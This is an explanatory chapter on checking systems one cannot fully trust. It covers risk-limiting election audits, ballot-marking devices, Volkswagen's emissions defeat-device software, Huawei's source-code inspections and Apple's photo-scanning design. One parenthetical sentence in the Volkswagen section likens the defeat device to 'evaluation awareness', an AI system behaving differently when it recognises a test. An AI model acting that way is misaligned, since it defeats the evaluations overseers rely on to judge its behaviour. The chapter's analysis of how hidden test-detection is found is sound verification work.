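Counting every race fully by hand would be slow, expensive, and usually unnecessary. The statistician Philip Stark and others developed the risk-limiting audit, in which auditors check only as many paper ballots as they need to confirm or correct the result. Stark (2022) defines it as an audit with a known maximum chance of failing to correct the result if the reported winner did not win. That maximum, called the risk limit, is often 5%.

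The simplest method for this kind of audit is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, designed to work without any detailed data from the voting machines. For a race between two candidates, it goes as follows:

1. Officials list where every paper ballot is, for example "box 14, 212 ballots".
2. They roll dice in public to produce a long random number. A published program uses this number to choose ballots from the list, and anyone can run the program to confirm the choice.
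3. People fetch each chosen ballot, read it by eye and update a running score, which begins at 1.
4. If the score reaches 20, they stop and the reported result stands.
5. If it does not, they draw more ballots. They can switch to a full hand count at any point, and its result replaces the machines' result if the two differ.

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%. Each ballot for Alice multiplies the score by 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. As in Bayes' rule, each ratio compares the chance of drawing such a ballot if the report is right with the chance if the race was a tie. If the first three ballots are for Alice, Alice and Bob, the score is 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9, or about 1.09. After 600 ballots that split 330 to 270, it is about 20.2 and the audit ends. If the 600 ballots split evenly, the score is about 0.05, and the officials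 should probably start planning a full count.

The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% limit, since 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the race was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average the score stays at 1. It's like a fair bet that starts with $1. A gambler who stops on reaching $20 cannot succeed more than one time in twenty, because his average winnings would then be more than the dollar he started with. If Bob really won, the odds are even worse for a false confirmation. (The 5% is the chance of confirming a wrong result, and does not mean that 5% of confirmed results are wrong. If the machines are usually right, far fewer are.)

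How many ballots does this take when the report is correct? Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The score has to climb to ln 20, about 3.00. A ballot for Alice adds 0.0953 and one for Bob subtracts 0.1054, so the average gain per ballot is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050.

Dividing 3.00 by 0.0050 gives about 600 ballots. The formula published for BRAVO adds a small correction, because the last ballot usually carries the score slightly past 20. If *s* is the winner's share and α is the risk limit, the average number of ballots is approximately

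[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2*s*)] ÷ [*s* ln(2*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln(2(1 − *s*))].

For a 5% risk limit and a correct report, this gives the following averages:

| Reported result | Margin | Average number of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 20 points | 153 |
| 55% to 45% | 10 points | 608 |
| 52.5% to 47.5% | 5 points | 2,415 |
| 51% to 49% | 2 points | 15,027 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 1 point | about 60,000 |

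Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots that officials must check. The formula does not include the total number of ballots cast, so a 10-point race needs about 600 ballots on average, whether it is held in one city or across Texas. In a small town with a close race, officials would do better to count every ballot. The number needed also varies by chance, and about one in ten audits of a correct 10-point result would need roughly 1,200 ballots or more.

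Most large races are not close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected audit sample for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was only 307 ballots.

According to Stark, BRAVO's main limitations are that it cannot use more efficient ways of sampling, some of which the law requires, and that it needs more ballots than methods that compare the paper with the machines' records. Georgia and Pennsylvania use such a comparison. Their counties store ballots in batches, draw some at random, and compare a hand count of each batch with the machine's total for it. In Pennsylvania's 2024 audit, officials checked 55 batches from 32 counties and found seven discrepancies, none larger than two votes, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*.

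Comparing hand counts with machine totals fails as a check if somebody can change the totals after learning which batches the auditors will count. Georgia guards against this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. When the audit of its June 2026 runoff began, an official posted a hash of the file containing every batch total. Changing a single total would change the hash, so anyone who downloaded the file could confirm that it was the original. Workers hand-counted 401 batches, and their counts matched the machines' on over 99.99% of votes, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

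### Do voters check their printed ballots?

All this assumes that the paper shows what the voter wanted. A voter who fills in a ballot by hand can make mistakes, but a hacker cannot change what she marks. Many counties instead use ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print a completed ballot for the voter to put into a scanner. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) object that a hacked device could print the wrong name, and auditors would then accurately count the wrong votes. Rivest and Wack had warned that software independence disappears if voters find the paper too hard to check.

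In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (January 2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice wrong votes on their printed ballots. They altered real voting machines to print one wrong vote on each ballot, then used them in a mock election with 241 people at the Ann Arbor public library. Without prompting, only 40% looked over their ballots and 6.6% reported the error. A sign above the scanner telling people to check did not help, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020). People did better when poll workers told them aloud to check, or when they had a written list of the candidates they meant to vote for.

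A rate of 6.6% is low enough for an attacker to reverse a close race. Suppose 100,000 people use the devices and the true result is 50,500 to 49,500. An attacker switches 540 votes from the winner to the loser. About 36 of those voters notice and get a new ballot. The other 504 do not, and the loser wins by eight votes. Across 50 polling places, the 36 complaints average less than one at each. A poll worker will naturally assume that the voter touched the wrong name, and the voter, like the bank customers with phantom withdrawals, cannot prove otherwise.

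Real voters might check their ballots more carefully than people in a mock election, who have little reason to care whether their ballot is correct. But Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* cites a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks at a real polling place, where half of the voters did not look at their ballots. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests.

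Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) replied in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that voters can check their ballots but mostly choose not to, based on a mock election with 108 people. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants who were required to look for changes made only four errors in 1,440 contests. This is encouraging for people who design voter instructions, but the ability to check gives little protection against an attacker when most voters don't use it.

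Wallach (2019), who also co-wrote the Diebold analysis, argues instead in *On the security of ballot marking devices* that officials can audit the devices themselves and so keep their advantages for voters who find them easier to use. Bernhard and colleagues answer that testing cannot rule out an attack. In the example above, where the attacker alters about one ballot in 185, testers would have to cast about 550 practice votes to have a 95% chance of seeing an altered one. A large county could do this, but the test works only if the software cannot distinguish testers from real voters.

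The simplest remedy is to have most people mark ballots by hand and reserve the devices for those who need them. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 voters use the devices, the attacker has to alter more than a tenth of their ballots to change the result. The 36 or so complaints would then come from 5,000 people instead of 100,000, and about 30 practice votes would give officials a 95% chance of catching the fault.

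### Whether audits persuade anyone

Georgia instead gave the devices to every in-person voter. *No Simple Answers* (2022), a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology, recounts that the state replaced its paperless machines under a court order a year before the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden then won the state by about 12,000 votes out of five million, and Donald Trump and his allies attacked the machines.

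Because the margin was so small, BRAVO would have needed a sample of nearly a million ballots at a 5% risk limit. Georgia instead counted all five million by hand, which would have been impossible with the old machines because they left no paper to count. The count confirmed that Biden had won and found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of the original totals.

The hand count was about as strong as evidence of this kind can be, yet Trump kept saying that he had won Georgia, and polls over the following years found that most Republicans doubted Biden's victory nationally. This was partly because a hand count shows only that the machines added up the ballots correctly, and many of the allegations were about who had cast the ballots or how they had got into the boxes. Many people also learned about the count from politicians they already supported or distrusted.

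Audits have become more common since then. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of the Senate race that James Talarico won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. By BRAVO's formula, auditing a race with a 12-point margin requires checking only about 420 ballots on average. According to the state's announcement in Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026), 16 other states conduct similar audits. In Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026), the election lawyer Cris Feldman expected the audit to confirm the result but was less sure that officeholders would respect it.

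Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, describes his approach as "verify, then trust" (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). The state hand-counts batches of ballots and also has a company, Enhanced Voting, check images of every ballot. The company found 14 discrepancies among more than 1.5 million ballots in November 2025 (WSB Radio, *Georgia Secretary of State says ballot audit confirms accuracy of November elections*) and 204 among 4.2 million a year later (CBS News, *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit*, 2026). The image check covers every race, but it cannot replace the hand count because it depends on more software and on accurate images.

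Georgia's devices also print a QR code, and the scanners count the code instead of the words beside it. Voters cannot read a QR code, so they cannot check the part of the ballot that the machine counts. Auditors can catch a mismatch because they read the words. Georgia's legislature nevertheless voted to ban the codes from official counts. It has since moved the deadline from July 2026 to January 2027, and the state plans to have a new system in place for the 2028 elections.

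Wyoming's legislature required a hand count of 5% of ballots in certain races in 2026, after complaints about the machines two years earlier. All 23 counties confirmed the machine totals, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Campbell County found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to mistakes by the people counting. The hand count cost about $500 in some counties and $70 in another.

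The audit's effect on public confidence is harder to judge. In a University of Wyoming survey, 84% of respondents expected an accurate count in their state and county, but a single figure cannot show whether the audit changed anyone's mind. Campbell County's clerk, Cindy Lovelace, hoped the audit would raise that percentage. Some other clerks had not yet heard any feedback about it.

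## Volkswagen's engine software and Huawei's network code

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognise American regulators' emissions test, much as a cleverly rigged ballot-marking device could recognise practice votes. Britain checked Huawei's network equipment differently, by having vetted specialists read the source code, but they could not show that it was the same code running in British networks.

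### Why a fixed test is easy to recognise

Carmakers in the United States must show that a new model meets limits on several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. In the main test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The American city schedule, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Regulators publish the schedule so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. But *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

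Manufacturers have a reason to use this information, because cleaning diesel exhaust has drawbacks. For example, an engine that recirculates some of its exhaust produces less nitrogen oxide but more soot, which clogs the car's particulate filter. According to a New York State complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filters would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000. A carmaker can avoid this problem by cleaning the exhaust fully in the laboratory and less thoroughly on the road. Under American law, a mechanism that does this is a defeat device, unless it serves an exempt purpose such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage.

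General Motors used a defeat device before Volkswagen did. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine from stalling. This pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit, but official testers kept the air conditioning off, so they never measured the excess. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars. Regulators therefore knew two decades before the Volkswagen scandal that a car could behave differently outside the test, but they still did not require road tests for passenger cars.

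### The West Virginia road tests

European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on certain roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out whether diesels sold in the United States did the same. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre.

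Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported their results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They explain that they got two of their three cars from rental agencies and the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare them. They put a portable gas analyser in each car and drove five routes in California: a motorway, a mountain road, and the city streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle and back.

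The report calls the cars A, B and C. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two worst performers were Volkswagens. The press identified the other as a BMW X5. The table gives nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the federal limit, which is about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Engine | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
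|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 2.0 litres | about 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | 2.0 litres | about 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | 3.0 litres | not tested for the study | at or below 1, except about 10 on the mountain road |

The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, produced the laboratory results by running both Volkswagens through the official test cycle at its own facility. The team also compared the portable analyser with the laboratory's instruments to check that the equipment had not caused the gap.

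There were some innocent reasons to expect higher emissions on the road. The cars carried about 300 kg of people and equipment, which made them around 10% heavier than in the laboratory, and some of the roads were steep. Car A also emitted more while burning soot out of its filter, in one case nearly twice as much. But none of this comes close to explaining a factor of 15. The team also started each drive with a warm engine, which should have made the road results cleaner, because the official cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. The Los Angeles city route followed nearly the same streets that engineers had used to develop the official schedule.

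Car C met the limit on four of the five routes, which largely rules out the explanation that no diesel could meet it on these roads. The comparison is imperfect because car C was bigger and had a different engine. Car B, one of the Volkswagens, also stayed below the limit on flat stretches of the long trip, with cruise control set to about 120 km/h.

Thompson and colleagues found that two of the three cars they tested behaved very differently on the road and in the laboratory, but their measurements could not show why. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about other models or about a whole technology.

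### How the regulators got an explanation

The California regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain the excess emissions. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The two agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed defeat devices. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company disclosed that the cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

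The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. Within days Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide used the software, as Scientific American reported. About half a million of them were in the United States.

The road tests cost less than a new luxury car and revealed a discrepancy that years of official testing had missed. But the researchers had no power to make Volkswagen explain it, and the company resisted the regulators for more than a year. It confessed only after the regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market. California's Secretary of State had used similar power over voting-machine vendors, but the sub-postmasters had no comparable power over the Post Office.

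### What the software did

Contag and colleagues worked out how the cars recognised a test. They obtained copies of the engine software from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. They also found technical documents on the enthusiasts' sites, apparently written by Bosch, which made the engine computers. They could not be certain that these documents were authentic, but the important parts they checked matched the code. The documents referred to the test detector as an "acoustic condition". It worked roughly as follows:

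1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the air pressure and the temperatures of the fuel, oil and coolant are within certain ranges. If they are, it assumes that a test has begun and runs the engine in its clean mode.
2. It keeps track of the time and of how far the car has gone.
3. It compares these figures with several stored profiles. A profile gives the shortest and longest distances that a car could have covered by each moment of a particular official test.
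4. If the car's distance falls outside a profile, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the trip.
5. Once it has ruled out every profile, it switches to the settings for ordinary driving.

Suppose a profile allows between 5 and 7 km after ten minutes (invented figures). A car on a motorway might have gone 15 km by then, and a car in a traffic jam only 2 km. Either distance would show that the car was not undergoing that test.

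The software treated every drive as a test until it had evidence otherwise, because treating a test as a real journey could make the car fail and expose the scheme. The opposite error only made the car run cleanly for a while, which nobody noticed.

Later versions used more profiles, and some, including one that fitted ten different official tests, were so loose that ordinary driving would have matched them more often. Four versions for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released in December 2014, solved this problem by also checking the steering wheel. A car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners, so if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out the looser profiles. California was already investigating Volkswagen when these versions came out.

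For anyone interested in emissions on the road, then, the laboratory test was nearly worthless. A car with sound emission controls would pass, and so would a car with a defeat device. In terms of Bayes' rule, the ratio was about 1, the same as for a firm that would say its safeguard worked regardless. (AI researchers worry about a similar problem with their own tests, which they call evaluation awareness.)

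The researchers also wrote a program to search for test profiles automatically. It successfully analysed 924 versions of the software, taking under two minutes each on average. It found a detector in 406 of them, and 333 of those had at least one active profile. A detector does no harm unless it changes how the engine runs, so the researchers also checked the exhaust recirculation system and confirmed that the detector affected its settings in 247 versions.

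This method avoids the weakness of a laboratory test, because code that recognises a test is in the software whether or not a test is running. But the program finds only the kind of cheating its authors already knew about. They found a different kind in the Fiat 500X by manually reading the code and documents. That car cleaned out its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the standard European test lasted just under 20 minutes.

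Fiat Chrysler announced in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, or to run emission controls only during one. Both statements could be literally true of cars that used a timer, which detects nothing and also leaves the controls on at the start of an ordinary drive. Schneier's advice to ask what an unscrupulous writer could have done applies well here. It would have been more useful to ask the company whether its cars became dirtier after half an hour.

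Contag and colleagues report that Bosch wrote the code for both carmakers, which then chose the settings that activated it. They found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. An inspector who visited only Volkswagen might therefore have found the settings as a list of numbers, without the code needed to understand what they did.

### Road tests after the scandal

Regulators could make their tests harder to recognise by varying them. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* later described a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's behaviour without access to its code.

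The British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the standard. The manufacturers mostly did not deny that their cars reduced emission controls on the road, but argued that they qualified for exemptions, such as the one for protecting the engine. Road tests can therefore show that a safeguard is not working in normal use, but showing that somebody disabled it illegally takes evidence of what the software does and why.

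### Huawei's evaluation centre

British telephone companies began buying equipment from Huawei, a Chinese firm, in the 2000s. The British government worried that China could use the equipment to spy on the country or disrupt its networks. A laboratory test would not have ruled this out, because a hidden back door could stay inactive until someone sent it the right signal. Huawei and the government therefore agreed to have specialists examine the equipment and its source code. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury.

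Huawei's British subsidiary owns and funds the centre. Its staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and in 2017 the centre removed three new recruits who had failed vetting. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves the centre's inspection programme. An Oversight Board has supervised the arrangement since 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from the government and the telephone companies. The accountants Ernst & Young check each year that the centre can operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

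Huawei paid the inspectors' salaries, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but it could not freely choose their work or give them security clearance, and they reported their results directly to the telephone companies. The board's members, including Huawei's own executive, also unanimously approved the highly critical *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). This made the findings more credible, because a company has little reason to endorse false criticism of itself.

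In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance" of this, largely because of two problems with the code.

Huawei's headquarters had sent the centre only part of the source code for its products. It sent all the code again by December 2017, three months ahead of schedule, and every new package contained more code than the old one. The board did not accuse Huawei of deliberately withholding the missing parts. But inspectors had been issuing evaluations for years without being able to check those parts for flaws.

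The inspectors also could not match the source code to the software in use, because compiling the code produced a different result from the version that Huawei distributed. Huawei then examined four products from different parts of its range and found the same problem in all four. After much work by both sides, one of them could be built reliably by the time of the 2018 report, but no British network was using that version yet.

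### How a reproducible build works

Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different binaries, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The compiler might insert the date, the name of a folder or a random number, or it might process the files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so that an inspector can check a binary as follows:

1. The firm gives her all the source code, along with a list of the exact compiler, tools and settings that it used.
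2. She compiles the code on her own computer.
3. She obtains a copy of the binary that is actually in use, preferably from the telephone company rather than the manufacturer.
4. She calculates a hash of each binary and compares the two.

If the hashes match, the binary in use is almost certainly identical to the one she made from the source code she has read. If they differ, she learns little, because a changed date and a hidden back door would both produce a mismatch. She could investigate every difference by hand, but a large product might contain thousands. Huawei's inspectors faced this problem with most of its products.

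In Thompson's attack, clean source code produces a corrupt binary. A reproducible build exposes the simplest version of this trick, in which the firm shows inspectors one program and ships another. It also exposes an intruder's tampering with the firm's compiling computer, if the inspector's computer is clean. It does not expose a corrupt compiler that the firm and the inspector both use, because both would produce the same corrupt binary and the hashes would match. Wheeler's comparison with an unrelated compiler deals with that case. Neither method helps if the flaw is in the published source code and the inspector overlooks it.

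### Seventy copies of the same component

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) said Huawei had made "no material progress" on these problems. By then the centre had 38 staff and had found further defects. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 in 2017.

The clearest example concerned OpenSSL, a free software component that many programs use to encrypt their communications. In one version of a product's software, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies, from 14 releases. When OpenSSL's developers fix a flaw, they publish a description of it along with the corrected release. A manufacturer with hundreds of copies then has to find and correct each one, rather than replace a single copy, and attackers can use the description to look for any it missed. A later version of the product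 had only six complete copies, but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's programmers were also supposed to use safer versions of certain functions that copy data in memory, because the ordinary ones can let an attacker overwrite other parts of a program. The inspectors found places where the code used the safe function's name but redefined it to call the unsafe function. Someone who searched the code for the approved names would have concluded that the programmers had followed the rule.

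*UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, quotes the board's description of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. It adds that the board did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors did not claim to have found a planted back door.

They had not shown that there was no back door either. Attackers can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one, and a spy who wanted to hide a deliberate flaw would make it look like an accident. Strange code stands out in a well-written program, and somebody will ask about it, but it is much harder to notice among hundreds of ordinary mistakes. Poor engineering therefore made the lack of evidence for a back door less reassuring than it would have been in a better product.

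The reports also did not show that Huawei's equipment was worse than its competitors'. Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so outsiders could not compare them fairly.

Huawei replied that it took the board's concerns very seriously and had begun a company-wide programme, with an initial budget of $2 billion, to improve its software engineering. It had told Parliament that visible results would take three to five years. It again denied that it would ever spy for the Chinese government. The budget suggested that Huawei intended to improve, but the board wrote that it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete the programme. It asked for sustained evidence of better software, which the evaluation centre and the NCSC would have to verify.

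### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the country's 5G mobile networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest. The NCSC considered the company a high risk because of the poor engineering found in the inspections, China's record of cyberattacks on Britain, and Chinese laws that could force the company to help the state.

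In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which made it much harder for Huawei to get chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and it was no longer confident of managing the risks. On 14 July the government banned telephone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

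The sanctions were probably the decisive reason for the removal. When the government allowed Huawei to stay in January, the board had already published two reports offering only limited assurance, and the inspectors published no comparable finding between then and July. Ministers were also under pressure from the American government and members of Parliament in their own party, so the official explanation may be incomplete. The inspections still had some influence, because a company that could not show which code was running in its existing products was unlikely to do better with redesigned ones.

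The centre's work continued after the decision because the old equipment would remain in use for years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* came out late, partly because of the work of analysing the sanctions. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, the board could still provide only limited assurance.

### Behaviour under test and code on paper

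Repeating the emissions test or inspecting Huawei's code more thoroughly would not have closed the main gap in either check. The emissions test measured what a real car did, but only during half an hour that its software could recognise, so more laboratory runs of the same cycle would have produced more passes for Volkswagen. The inspectors in Banbury could look for harmful behaviour under any conditions, but they were checking the code that Huawei had supplied. Reading it more carefully would not have shown them what was running in a British telephone exchange.

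Contag and colleagues came closer to covering both gaps, because they examined the software that Volkswagen actually distributed and looked for code that behaved differently in a test than on the road. They also had the advantage of knowing that Volkswagen had cheated, which the West Virginia team did not know when it found the problem by driving customers' cars on ordinary roads.

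## Apple's photo scanning plan and its checkable cloud for AI

The inspectors who read Huawei's code could not show that it was the same code running in British networks. Apple designed its cloud service for AI, Private Cloud Compute, so that a customer's phone makes this comparison before sending any personal data. Three years before introducing the service, Apple had announced a system for finding images of child sexual abuse in people's photo collections, also with elaborate safeguards and much published detail. Few experts doubted the cryptography, but critics worried about what a government might later make Apple do with the system, and Apple withdrew it before launch.

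### How the photo scanning plan worked

Companies that store customers' photos commonly look for known abuse images by comparing fingerprints. A child-safety organisation computes a fingerprint, a short code, from each illegal image in its files, and the company does the same for each photo that a customer uploads. Firms use perceptual hashes, which depend on what the picture looks like, because an ordinary hash changes completely if the picture is shrunk even slightly. Caudill (2021) explains that the common PhotoDNA system gives an altered copy a similar fingerprint, whereas Apple's NeuralHash aimed to give it an identical one, which made private matching simpler.

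A company that scans photos on its own servers has to be able to see all of them. Apple divided the work between the phone and the server so that it would see only the matches. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) described the following steps:

1. Child-safety organisations supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that appear on the lists of at least two organisations, under different governments.
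2. Apple scrambles the combined list with a secret number and includes it in the iPhone's operating system.
3. When the phone uploads a photo to iCloud, it compares the photo's fingerprint with the scrambled list. It puts the result and a small copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", without learning whether the photo matched.
4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only after the account passes a threshold of about 30 matches.
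5. The servers check the small copies against a second, different kind of fingerprint, and then a human reviewer looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which works with the police.

The third step uses private set intersection, a way for two parties to find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. The phone makes a key from the photo's fingerprint and an entry from the scrambled list, and locks the voucher with it. Apple can work out the same key from its secret number and open the voucher only if the photo matches that entry.

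Apple added a threshold to this method, so that it cannot open even matching vouchers until there are enough of them. The phone locks the contents with another key, then splits that key into pieces and puts one in each voucher. Suppose the key is 7 and two pieces are enough to recover it. The phone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and uses points on the line as the pieces. The point (1, 10) alone does not reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. With (2, 13) as well, Apple can draw the line and see that it crosses at 7. To require 30 pieces, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. It also sends some dummy vouchers, so that Apple cannot count an account's real matches before they reach the threshold.

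Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, vouched for this design after more than 25 years of cryptographic research. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.) Apple's stated safeguards went beyond the cryptography:

- The chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year.
- No single government could add an image to the list.
- Every iPhone would have the same list and the same matching software. Apple would publish a hash of the list, which owners could compare with the one on their phones.
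- Outside auditors could confirm that the list contained only fingerprints that the organisations had in common.
- A person would look at the images before Apple reported anyone.
- Apple would refuse any demand to add other kinds of images.

Researchers could have checked several of these claims by examining the iPhone's software. For the last one, they had only Apple's word.

### The chance of a false match

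Apple had compared 100 million photographs that did not show abuse with the American list of fingerprints, and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images found none. To be cautious, the company assumed an error rate of one in a million. It described this as a margin of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the assumed rate was only about 33 times the rate in the first test.

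Take a customer with 100,000 innocent photos. At one chance in a million each, the expected number of false matches is

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1.

If each photo's chance is independent of the others, the probability of exactly *k* false matches is very nearly e^(−0.1) × 0.1^*k* ÷ *k*!. Adding up the probabilities from the threshold upwards gives the chance that Apple would wrongly flag this customer's account:

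| Matches required | Chance of reaching the threshold by accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| 5 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | about 1 in 3 × 10⁶² |

Without a threshold, Apple would wrongly flag about a tenth of such customers, but 30 accidental matches are practically impossible. Even a threshold of 10 would have kept this customer's chance of being wrongly flagged below one in a trillion. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. By the same formula, a library would need nearly six million photos for the chance to reach one in a trillion at a threshold of 30.

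Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the 100 million test photos, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images alike. A collection of baby pictures, for example, might produce more false matches than one of landscapes. But even if a customer's photos were 100 times more likely to match than Apple assumed, the chance of 30 false matches would be about one in four million, which would break Apple's promise but still be small.

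The assumption that false matches are independent is a bigger weakness. People take many nearly identical pictures of the same thing, and a fingerprint that survives small changes will tend to match all of them or none, so thirty shots of one birthday cake are far from 30 separate chances of a false match. The second fingerprint and the human reviewer would probably have caught this, but then those checks would have protected the customer, not the one-in-a-trillion odds.

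### Deliberate matches and government demands

The sum also assumes that false matches happen by accident, but someone could try to cause them on purpose. In mid-August 2021, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. In principle, an attacker could send harmless-looking pictures of this kind to an enemy and hope they ended up in the enemy's iCloud account.

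Apple had planned for this. According to Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, the second fingerprint would filter out false matches before a reviewer saw them. An attacker would have to fool both fingerprints with about 30 pictures, and even then the reviewer would see that the pictures were harmless. These were decent defences against a malicious acquaintance.

They were less convincing against a government that wanted to find, for example, everyone who had saved a particular protest poster. In the United States, Apple could not legally possess the original abuse images, so it could not check what pictures the fingerprints on the list came from. Georgia's election officials used a hash to show that nobody had changed their batch totals. Apple's published hash would similarly have shown that every phone had the same list, but not what was in the pictures.

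Apple answered that a government would have to corrupt organisations in two jurisdictions and also coerce the reviewers, who would otherwise see that a flagged image was only a political poster and not report the user. This makes it hard to misuse the system secretly. But two governments can cooperate, and a government can also pass a law that requires a company to search for something else. Apple might then have to leave the country to keep its promise to refuse.

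MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared this kind of mass surveillance. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, some Apple employees also criticised the plan. Thousands of people signed *An Open Letter Against Apple's Privacy-Invasive Content Scanning Technology* (2021), calling on Apple to stop the deployment and reaffirm its commitment to end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

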